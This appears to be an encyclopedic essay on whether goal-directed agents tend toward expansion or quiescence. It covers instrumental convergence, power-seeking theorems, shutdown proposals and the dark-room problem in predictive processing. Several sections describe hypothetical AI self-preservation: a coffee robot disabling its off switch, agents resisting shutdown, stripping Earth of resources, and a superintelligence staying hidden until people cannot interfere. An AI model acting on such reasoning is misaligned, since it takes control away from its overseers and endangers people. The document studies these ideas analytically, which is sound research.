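# Why goal-directed agents might seek quiescence rather than expansion

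## What quiescence and expansion mean for an agent with a goal

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. A capable agent might tend toward expansion or its opposite, quiescence. An agent expands when it gains resources, capabilities, security or control beyond what its present activity needs. It becomes quiescent when it settles into inactivity or a fixed, undemanding state, or brings about its own termination, because its goal or training favours that.

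Expansion has received most of the attention, largely because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals will share intermediate ones such as survival and resources. Quiescence has come up separately in theories of the brain, in failures of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and in proposals for machines that seek their own shutdown. Which tendency should we expect from a capable agent, and what about its goal or training determines this? An agent may have neither tendency, like the many machines that do a job and wait for the next one. It may also have both, since an agent that wants quiet above all might gather a good deal of power to secure it.

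### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts on the third square from the left in a corridor nine squares long. The leftmost square is an exit, and the rightmost has a lamp that somebody wants lit. At every tick, the robot moves one square or stays put. The designer gives it a numerical reward of minus 1 for each tick, whatever it does, and plus 10 for lighting the lamp. The run ends when the robot reaches either end of the corridor.

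One such run is an episode, and the two end squares are terminal states. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in every square, including squares it may never visit. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Lighting the lamp takes six ticks, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Leaving takes two ticks, for a return of −2. Standing still for a hundred ticks gives a return of −100. The best policy is therefore to go right from every square.

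Designers usually discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. They pick a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and compute the return as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the lamp is worth about 1.2, the exit about −1.9, and standing still forever exactly −10, whereas the undiscounted sum for standing still would be minus infinity. Discounting therefore lets designers compare staying forever with leaving quickly.

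By convention, the rewards after a terminal state are zero forever. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many algorithms for training agents to imitate an expert assume this implicitly. The convention matters because zero is worse than a future of positive rewards but better than a future of negative ones. In the negative case, the result can be termination bias, a pull towards ending the episode early.

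Suppose the robot's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is a lit lamp. If its battery is low, charging is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because a flat battery would strand it short of the lamp. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) observed that survival can also be an instrumental goal: an agent that places no final value on its own existence still has a reason to keep existing if its goal lies in the future and its presence would help achieve it. Charging for a six-square trip is ordinary activity, but hoarding every battery in the building, or bolting the door so that nobody can ever turn the lamp off, is expansion.

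### Four things that pass for inactivity

People say that an agent "does nothing" when they mean quite different things, and the corridor has room for four of them.

The robot can end the run. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formally defined death for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. Death means that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The probabilities that AIXI's world model assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and the researchers interpreted the shortfall as the chance of dying. If the total is 0.9, the chance of dying is 0.1. They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever, so an agent can weigh its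 own death without an explicit concept of it.

However, the system continues to exist after a training episode ends. The trainer puts the robot back on the third square and runs the same policy again, perhaps millions of times. A habit of leaving early learned under those conditions differs from a readiness to shut down for good.

Freezing is different because the robot continues to exist. In the "freezing robot problem", a robot moving through a crowd stops because its surroundings have become so complex that its planner rates every path forward as unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) treats this as the extreme form of bad pacing, which also includes a self-driving car creeping across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which freezing began only at 0.55.

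Staying put can also be the best plan. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a small grid in which each move has a 10% chance of veering left and a 10% chance of veering right, and one of the two exits carries a penalty of 1. When the penalty per step is small (less than about 0.022), the optimal policy on two squares beside the bad exit is to move straight into a wall. On the corner square, only one attempt in ten moves the agent, so it spends ten steps there on average before it slips to a safer square.

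The robot may instead do the least that suffices, lighting the lamp and then stopping because nothing remains to do. A modest goal alone is not enough to produce this behaviour. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility and further effort carries no penalty, it could keep checking the count after the last clip, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, because each check makes it slightly more probable that there really are 32. Stopping requires something else, such as a penalty on effort or a rule that accepts "good enough". Where maintaining abilities uses resources, an agent may even shed some of them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain.

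Some quiet states need upkeep. If the designer instead gave the robot a reward of 1 for every tick in which the corridor is dark and silent, its reward would depend on a charged battery, a light switch that nobody touches and a door that stays shut. A visitor who found it sitting motionless in the dark might well conclude that it had frozen. The dark room problem concerns this kind of stillness. It is the objection that an agent which minimises surprise should find an unchanging place and stay there.

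These differences matter most when somebody comes in to switch the robot off. A robot on its way to the exit loses nothing. The robot in the dark loses all its later reward, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 10, so it has a reason to keep people out. Whether the robot that has lit its lamp loses anything depends on whether its goal was to light the lamp or to have it stay lit. The frozen robot may also lose something if it was only waiting for the crowd to clear.

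### What the designer rewards, what the policy does, what the agent prefers

Three claims are easy to confuse, but none implies another: that inactivity earns the most reward, that a trained policy is inactive, and that a system prefers inactivity.

The task itself determines whether inactivity earns the most reward, before any agent is trained. If the penalty per tick in the corridor rises from 1 to 3, lighting the lamp returns 10 − 18 = −8 and leaving returns −6. Leaving is the better choice whenever the penalty exceeds 2.5. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero. If it knows its environment and acts optimally, it shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

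A trained policy may not choose the behaviour that earns the most reward. A robot that never reached the exit during training has had no chance to learn how much reward leaving brings. Alex Turner makes the general point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that the theorems guaranteeing convergence on a reward-maximising policy rely on conditions, above all very thorough exploration, that real training does not meet. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, suggests a current example. Many language models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat in some ways that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Limited exploration can also cause the opposite error. A robot may sit still in a corridor where the lamp gives a large reward, because no training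 run ever reached the lamp.

Preference is harder to establish, since it concerns what the agent would do in situations that training did not cover. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that is more or less a corridor with obstacles and enemies. In training, a coin worth 10 always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The same failure could presumably happen with an exit. A robot that learned to leave by the left-hand door may only have learned to go left. If the designer then moves the exit to the other end, the robot will sit against the left wall and incur a penalty at every tick, and it would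 be odd to say that it wants its run to end.

Behavior that looks like expansion calls for the same caution. In another game from that study, the agents earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and the delay would lower their discounted return. This looks very much like hoarding, but the agents were repeating a habit from training, where collecting keys had been a means of opening more chests.

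*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern in the system's computation that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X. A preference for quiet would be a motivation in which X is quiet. The definition is meant for predicting outputs from inputs and does not imply that anything inside the machine resembles a human wish. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that motivations are worth distinguishing because identical behaviour in training can come from different ones, which can lead to radically different behaviour once the system is in use.

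Elliott Thornley proposed a more formal test for shutdown, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it does not care about tampering with the button as such. It follows that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterwards. If a robot sits in a corridor with no button in reach, its stillness is weak evidence about what it would do if it could reach one.

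### The main positions

Bostrom holds that a superintelligent agent without serious rivals would have a reason to acquire resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals. Thorstad replies that arguments for resistance to shutdown need substantial extra assumptions about what agents want, and cites Gallow and Sharadin as critics of arguments from instrumental convergence. In Martin and colleagues' analysis, an ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative, so the scale of the rewards can determine which it does. In neuroscience, critics of the theory that brains minimise surprise say it wrongly predicts a retreat to a dark room, but its defenders deny that it predicts this.

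Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes using quiescence as a failsafe in case an advanced system turns out more powerful than its makers expected. The system's primary goal would be shutdown, and useful work would be secondary. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could go wrong: an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown may stay on indefinitely to collect more reward. Bostrom doubts that a limited goal would keep an agent from expanding, since even an agent that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to harvest resources from outside that region to defend it.

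## The case that most goals lead to expansion

The case for expansion starts from an agent that plans well and has a harmless goal. That goal need not involve power or even the agent's own survival. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

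### From chess to self-defence

In a short talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Any improvement to its algorithms helps in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. A mistake that altered its goals would last just as long, so it also has reason to study itself before changing anything and to protect its current goals. It will also want to remove contradictions in its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and the robot's goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from.

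A robot whose goal is to play chess can't do so when it is switched off, so it also has a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for self-protection to this point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

Omohundro did notice one way the robot could end up doing very little. If its goal is to maximize a count it keeps of its wins, it can raise the count directly and never play again. He thought the designers would avoid this problem if they stated the goal in terms of real games.

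The best-known version of the survival argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell described a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell later turned this into a small decision problem, which the essay *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Russell said the optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference.

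Strictly, that holds only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. Suppose the chance of interference is 1% and pressing delays the coffee by one tick, with γ = 0.9. By pressing the button, the robot would give up 10% of the coffee's value to avoid a 1% risk of losing it, so it should leave the human alone.

The coffee robot is also certain about its goal, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows why this matters. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because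 a human who knows her own interests will stop the action only when it is bad. But suppose instead that the robot is certain the action is worth 10 and expects the human to press the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

Bostrom combined these observations in the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five shared aims: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better cognition, better technology, and more resources. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because filling out a tax return serves most people's ends, yet hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

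Most items on the list have exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as agents with the same goals remain. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence.

Bostrom's case is strongest for resource acquisition by a single superintelligence without serious rivals. Such an agent could use resources beyond the computers that run its own mind, because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including backups and defences. That technology would also make acquiring more resources far easier. One self-replicating probe could begin the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources added very little. Impatience would not necessarily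 prevent this, because an agent that discounts distant gains also discounts the distant effort of obtaining them. An agent in a weaker position might well not expand, either because it lacks the technology to do so easily or because competitors have already taken everything within reach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader version of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, a supplement to their book about superintelligence on the If Anyone Builds It website. They compare instrumental goals to fuel, which almost all drivers need wherever they are going. They expect a superintelligence to have many strange preferences, perhaps millions, rather than one tidy goal. This bears on lazy or easily satisfied agents, which look like exceptions to the thesis. If more resources could always further satisfy even one of a superintelligence's many preferences, the rest of the universe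 would be worth having.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put more weight on urgency. Humans might build a second superintelligence that would compete with the first for resources, and the first does not control when that happens. They therefore expect the first to favour plans that are fast, leave few decisions to anyone else, and stay hidden until people can no longer interfere.

### What "most goals" means

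None of these arguments gives "most goals" a precise meaning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined the phrase formally and proved theorems about it. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. They did not specify the reward function, which assigns a number to each state, so they could compare what agents with different reward functions would do in the same environment.

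Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning it leads only to itself whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues let it have a reward like any other state, and the agent then collects that reward at every step forever. Terminal states conventionally have zero reward. Under this change, a reward function can favour shutdown by giving it the highest reward.

In their main example, an agent can leave the starting state by shutting down, going left or going right. Going left takes it into a room with two states, but it can stay in only one of them; it has to leave the other and come back. Going right takes it into a similar room where it can stay in either state. The right room allows every pattern of visits that the left room does, once the states are relabeled, plus one more.

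The symmetry argument starts with any reward function that makes going left strictly best and swaps the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms, which makes going right strictly best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Going right is therefore best at least as often as going left. Similar swaps show that going to either room is best at least as often as shutting down.

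Turner and colleagues similarly define a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there. They exclude the present state's reward and rescale the total to keep it finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The state on the left where the agent can remain has a power of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

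Their broadest results concern agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to letting γ approach 1. Over an endless future, the rewards on the way to a destination contribute nothing to the average, so only the state or cycle where the agent ends up matters. At the other extreme, when γ = 0, an agent considers only the next state, so the number of options beyond it makes no difference.

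### Ten end states, one of them shutdown

Suppose a robot can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and we draw a reward for each state from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one reward function in ten and staying on is best for the other nine. With a thousand end states, shutdown would be best for one in a thousand.

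The calculation uses the following assumptions:

- The robot can reach each of the ten states with certainty and stay there for ever, and it has nowhere else to settle.
- It maximises average reward, so distances and rewards along the way do not matter. With ordinary discounting, the ten states would also have to be equally far away, with equal rewards en route.
- Rewards depend only on the state, and each draw is independent of the others.
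- Shutdown draws its reward from the same distribution as everything else. If its reward were fixed at zero, the answer would depend on how often the other rewards were negative.
- Ties have no chance of occurring, as with any continuous distribution.
- The robot knows its environment and acts optimally.
- Nobody has chosen the reward function with a purpose in mind.

Turner and colleagues can make the argument without drawing the numbers at random. Any ten different numbers can be assigned to the ten states in 3,628,800 ways, and shutdown gets the largest number in 362,880 of them, which is again one in ten. The researchers compare this to a vote among the rearrangements, which shutdown loses whichever ten numbers are used. For environments in general, their theorems establish only that shutdown cannot win the vote, and the margin may be much narrower than nine to one.

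Counting every rearrangement equally is still an assumption. The researchers acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

In Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost has one move that ends the game and others that keep thousands of possible futures open. Turner and colleagues proved that, across possible reward functions, agents maximising average reward tend to avoid the fatal move. Most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

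An agent can stay alive without expanding, however. In the ten-state example, few reward functions favour shutdown because it is a single state, and each of the other nine states is favoured just as rarely. If the robot could sit idle in six of those nine, then six reward functions in ten would favour sitting idle. Turner and colleagues similarly note that, under their result, a robot idling in the middle of a room will tend not to stay in that particular spot for ever, though it may well stop there for a while.

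The step from survival to gathering resources is a conjecture in their paper. They expected that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but had no formal account of when this happens. They also constructed an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Philosophers have raised wider doubts about how well such results predict behaviour, including Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent goal but points out that this goal often fails to rank an agent's options.

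### Agents with a history of training

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power does not require optimality. A decision procedure only needs to be "retargetable", which roughly means that rearranging the rewards can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. They found this property in many procedures, including some that learn by interacting with an environment.

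Training also shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not drawn at random from all conceivable goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether most of the goals that training leaves open still favor survival. These "training-compatible" goals are the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. For the CoinRun agents, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both training-compatible, because the coin was always at the end during training.

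Now suppose the agent reaches a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. In this model, shutdown gives its reward once, whereas other states give theirs on every visit, and the agent can return to some of them indefinitely. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can move directly into one such state and stay there, its discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown gives a reward of 5 and the other state gives 0.3 per visit, shutting down is better, with a total of 5 against 3. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is better, with a total of 50 against 0.3.

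Neither reward came up in training, so the goal after the swap is as compatible with training as the goal before it. The swap works for any state whose discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this bound is nine-tenths, as in the ten-state example. The number of states that qualify depends on how patient the agent is. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent could remain for ever does not qualify if it takes more than 22 steps to reach, but at a higher γ it might.

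Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that they assume a lot. The agent must learn a goal, and it must be equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. Rewards cannot be negative, which excludes agents that are penalized for every further step. They also assume that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. This assumption is strong because it means training has not constrained any reward that still affects the choice, so it is not very surprising that the count resembles the one for untrained agents. A version in which old and new situations overlapped would be more informative about systems that people might actually build.

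### Why an indifferent agent might still take everything

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), makes a more direct argument about resources. It models a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and its options in each one depend on how much it allocates there. Some actions use up resources and others yield new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of one score per region, based only on the region's final state. An agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens.

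Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "cheap lunch" to mean a plan that may need resources at first but returns them and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually do. They proved that if the agent can carry out a cheap lunch with resources it is not using elsewhere, at least one of its optimal strategies extracts resources from such a region. If those resources also let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares mildly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

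Their toy example, the Bit Universe, consists of rows of cells that each contain a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which reads 0000, and does not care about a neighbouring region that reads 1010. Using only its home region, it could burn two cells to convert the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the whole neighbouring region instead, it can convert all four cells at home and score 4.

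Now suppose the agent cares a little about its neighbour and values a 1 there at 0.4 of a 1 at home. If it spares the two 1s next door, it can manage only three at home, for a total of 3.8. Burning everything gives it 4, so it does that. It would spare the neighbour's 1s only if they were worth more than half as much as those at home.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to Earth, disagreeing with writers who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. They argue that this abundance is irrelevant unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, which they find implausible because every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They expect an agent to trade with humans only while trade brings in more than force would.

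The model is simple. Its agent knows the consequences of everything it does and stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Only the final state counts, so effort and delay carry no penalty in themselves. An agent that minded either might ignore a region with few resources. Every strategy must also end with the agent halting in all regions at once. An agent in the Bit Universe strips its surroundings of resources and then becomes completely inactive, so expansion and quiescence can be successive stages of the same plan.

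## The dark room problem in theories of the brain

According to one influential family of theories in neuroscience, the brain's only job is to predict its sensory input with as little error as possible. The dark room problem is the question of why, if this is true, anyone ever leaves a dark, silent room, where sensory input is easy to predict. The problem matters outside neuroscience too, because the goal of minimising surprise seems to favour stillness.

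### A brain that runs on predictions

These theories are called predictive processing. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) introduces them through a puzzle about vision. A single pattern of light on the retina could come from many different scenes, so the brain needs some idea of which scenes are likely. The theories propose that the brain has a model of the world arranged in levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and adjusts its prediction using the prediction error, the part it missed, which is sent back up. When somebody hears clanging behind a door marked "KITCHEN", the higher levels already assign a high probability to pots and pans as the source.

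The brain supposedly weights each error by its estimate of how reliable the error is. This weight is called precision. Similarly, anyone measuring the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro should put little weight on the figures from the Olympics.

The theory also covers movement. The brain can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation by changing the prediction, or by moving the body to change the sensation, which is called active inference. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a rising arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. The philosopher Andy Clark describes wanting a glass of water in the same way, as a prediction that one is drinking, which one makes true by drinking. In the more ambitious versions of the theory, all action comes from reducing such mismatches, and there is no separate set of desires.

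### Surprise and free energy

"Surprise" has a technical meaning here. For an agent with a model m, the surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −log₂ p(o | m)

and the unit is the bit. An observation that the model treats as certain costs 0 bits. One with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3. This differs from the feeling of surprise. In an example of Clark's, an audience at a magic show may gasp when an elephant appears on stage, although such things are fairly likely at a magic show.

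An agent can rarely calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up every way in which the world might have produced the observation. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that brains minimise a more tractable quantity, free energy. The agent holds a provisional belief q about the hidden causes s of what it observes, and its free energy is

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log₂ p(o)

where both probabilities p come from the agent's model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from the belief that the agent ought to hold after the observation. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give a proof of this bound.

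Suppose a camper hears a thump that had a probability of 1/8, and the evidence makes a cat and the wind equally likely causes. The surprise is 3 bits. If the camper is certain it was a cat, that belief diverges from the even odds by 1 bit, so the free energy is 4 bits. Changing the belief to even odds lowers the free energy to 3 bits, and the camper can then lower it further only by acting to change what they hear next.

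Friston's free energy principle extends the idea from brains to all living things. A snowflake melts when the air warms, whereas an organism acts to avoid extreme temperatures. To survive, it has to keep returning to a fairly small set of bodily states. Under certain assumptions, its average surprise over time equals its entropy, which measures how widely its states are scattered, so staying alive goes with low average surprise.

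### Eight sights and a dark room

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark) debate the problem in a dialogue. Thornton had already questioned where the agent's model comes from, and Friston had answered in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010).

In the dialogue, Thornton considers an agent that does not interpret its sensations and takes the probability of each one from how often it occurs. Such an agent should block out its senses or, absurdly, go to the least stimulating place it can find and never move again.

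Suppose an animal lives among eight equally likely sights and sees one of them at each glance. Each glance then carries 3 bits of surprise. In a dark room the view never changes, so an animal that has learned this gives darkness a probability of 1, and each glance carries no surprise. Over a thousand glances, its total surprise would be 3,000 bits outside and zero in the dark room.

Sims finds several complaints mixed together here. He uses "the negative problem" for the one just described, that minimising surprise seems to mean minimising stimulation. The positive problem is that even an agent with a reason to leave the room might do little of interest outside it, whereas real animals play and explore. He also discusses triviality, the worry that a theory flexible enough to handle both problems no longer predicts anything.

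### Built-in expectations

Friston answers the negative problem by arguing that surprise depends on the agent's model. The dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, but the principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations for an agent with a particular model. A football fan who arrives to find the ground empty has little to look at but still finds the scene surprising.

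Suppose, then, that the animal's model has a fixed probability of 1/1024 for darkness and divides the rest equally among the eight sights. Each sight still carries almost exactly 3 bits of surprise, but a glance at the dark now carries 10. A thousand glances add up to 10,000 bits inside the room and about 3,000 outside, so the animal should leave, even though the room is exactly as monotonous as before.

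An agent whose model predicts darkness should stay in the dark room. Friston and colleagues point out that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and Friston says that a dark room is unsurprising only to an agent that evolution or development has fitted to live in one. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a paper on how organisms and their surroundings fit each other, makes the same point about bats.

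This example depends on the animal's expectations being fixed. Suppose instead that the animal treated its expectations as a summary of 1,024 earlier glances, one of them dark, and updated them after every new glance. After 127 glances in the dark room, darkness would surprise it less than any of the eight sights. An agent that learns freely from experience can get used to the room, so the reply works only if some expectations resist learning.

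Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to study the problem and reject a different premise, the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. They attribute the paradox mainly to this belief. If accuracy is all that matters, the best place to be is the one easiest to describe. In active inference, however, a model can be crude as long as it helps the agent meet its goals. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) gives a simple coupling between sensation and movement as an example of such a model. Baltieri and Buckley's account explains why the dark room looked so attractive, but it leaves open what the agent's goals are.

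### Hunger is predictable too

Anyone who stayed in the dark room would get hungry, but hunger is easy to predict. The psychologists Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein on this in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020): "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If the person predicts each stage correctly, prediction error gives them no reason to get up.

The defenders therefore have to assume that an animal keeps expecting to be fed however long it goes hungry. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call such predictions optimistic. The body keeps predicting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and the resulting prediction error drives the animal to look for food.

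Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat, a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, and whatever else the body needs. The room meets every bodily expectation, but people would probably still leave. The defenders can add expectations about seeing friends and going on hikes, but then the expectations start to look like a list of things people want.

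It is also unclear why a thirsty person drinks when they could stop predicting that they will. Treating the prediction as impossible to revise seems too strong, because people do go without water during a religious fast or when they learn that the supply is unsafe. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer by appealing to the precision of predictions. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, and others gain it through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily ones. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may instead revise that expectation, so that something like a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

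Sims asks where the stubborn expectations come from. A cave animal cannot have learned to expect darkness just from regularities in its surroundings, since other species meet the same regularities, so the expectation must be innate. But if the brain stores it like any other belief, experience should change it. Sims suggests that some expectations are part of the body's own machinery. His example is a bacterium that photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night, because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Its internal clock keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours even without light, and a by-product of photosynthesis at the wrong time can reset it. The clock works like an expectation about daylight, although the bacterium has no brain.

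### Does the reply explain anything?

Thornton thought that this freedom to choose the model made the theory close to true by definition. He imagined several camera robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently, so they respond differently when a patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third models football well enough to recognise a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

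Clark and Friston replied that selection would narrow the choice, because robots with unsuitable models would not last. Friston also claimed that each environment has one optimal agent, the one with the lowest average free energy. Clark was not convinced, because a wood contains many species that live in quite different ways, and it is hard to say which is optimal. Friston accepted that "minimise surprise" is a tautology, in that agents that frequent unsurprising states are often in those states. But he thought the free energy principle added a substantive account of how organisms minimise surprise and why they must perceive at all.

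Sun and Firestone compare the problem to an earlier dispute. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all human behaviour, and Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves when alone. Skinner replied that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that self-reinforcement was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that we leave dark rooms because we predict we will not linger in them, since we could equally say that we dance because we predict we won't stay still.

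Van de Cruys and colleagues think ordinary psychology has the same problem, since "she gave to charity because she wanted to" is just as circular. In their view, predictive processing makes testable claims once a researcher has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, because everything the organism does should then follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Researchers can also establish some expectations independently, such as people's assumption that light comes from above, and then use them to explain something else.

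That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but accepting it means that the principle alone cannot predict whether an animal will sit still in a dark room. The prediction also depends on the animal's expectations, and for the animal among the eight sights, changing one number in those expectations reverses it.

The positive problem raises a similar issue about expansion. Sims quotes two critics who ask whether a wolf that suddenly finds abundant deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether somebody who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket. Wealth would be rare for that person, and therefore surprising. Sims answers that a deeper expectation of being fed or having resources could outweigh the shallower expectation of poverty. That may be right, but it means that here too, minimising surprise leads an agent to seek windfalls only if its expectations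 favour them.

### Leaving the room to learn

In another reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent which minimises surprise over the long run has a reason to be curious now. Leaving the room may increase prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside helps it predict better later.

To put this formally, they use expected free energy, which scores a plan by its likely consequences. For a plan π at one future step, a common version is

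G(π) = −E[log₂ p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s | o) ‖ q(s | π))]

The agent prefers plans with a low G. E means the average over the observations that the plan is likely to bring. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to observations the agent wants, so the first term is low when the plan serves the agent's goals. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Minimising G therefore means maximising goal-related value plus information gain.

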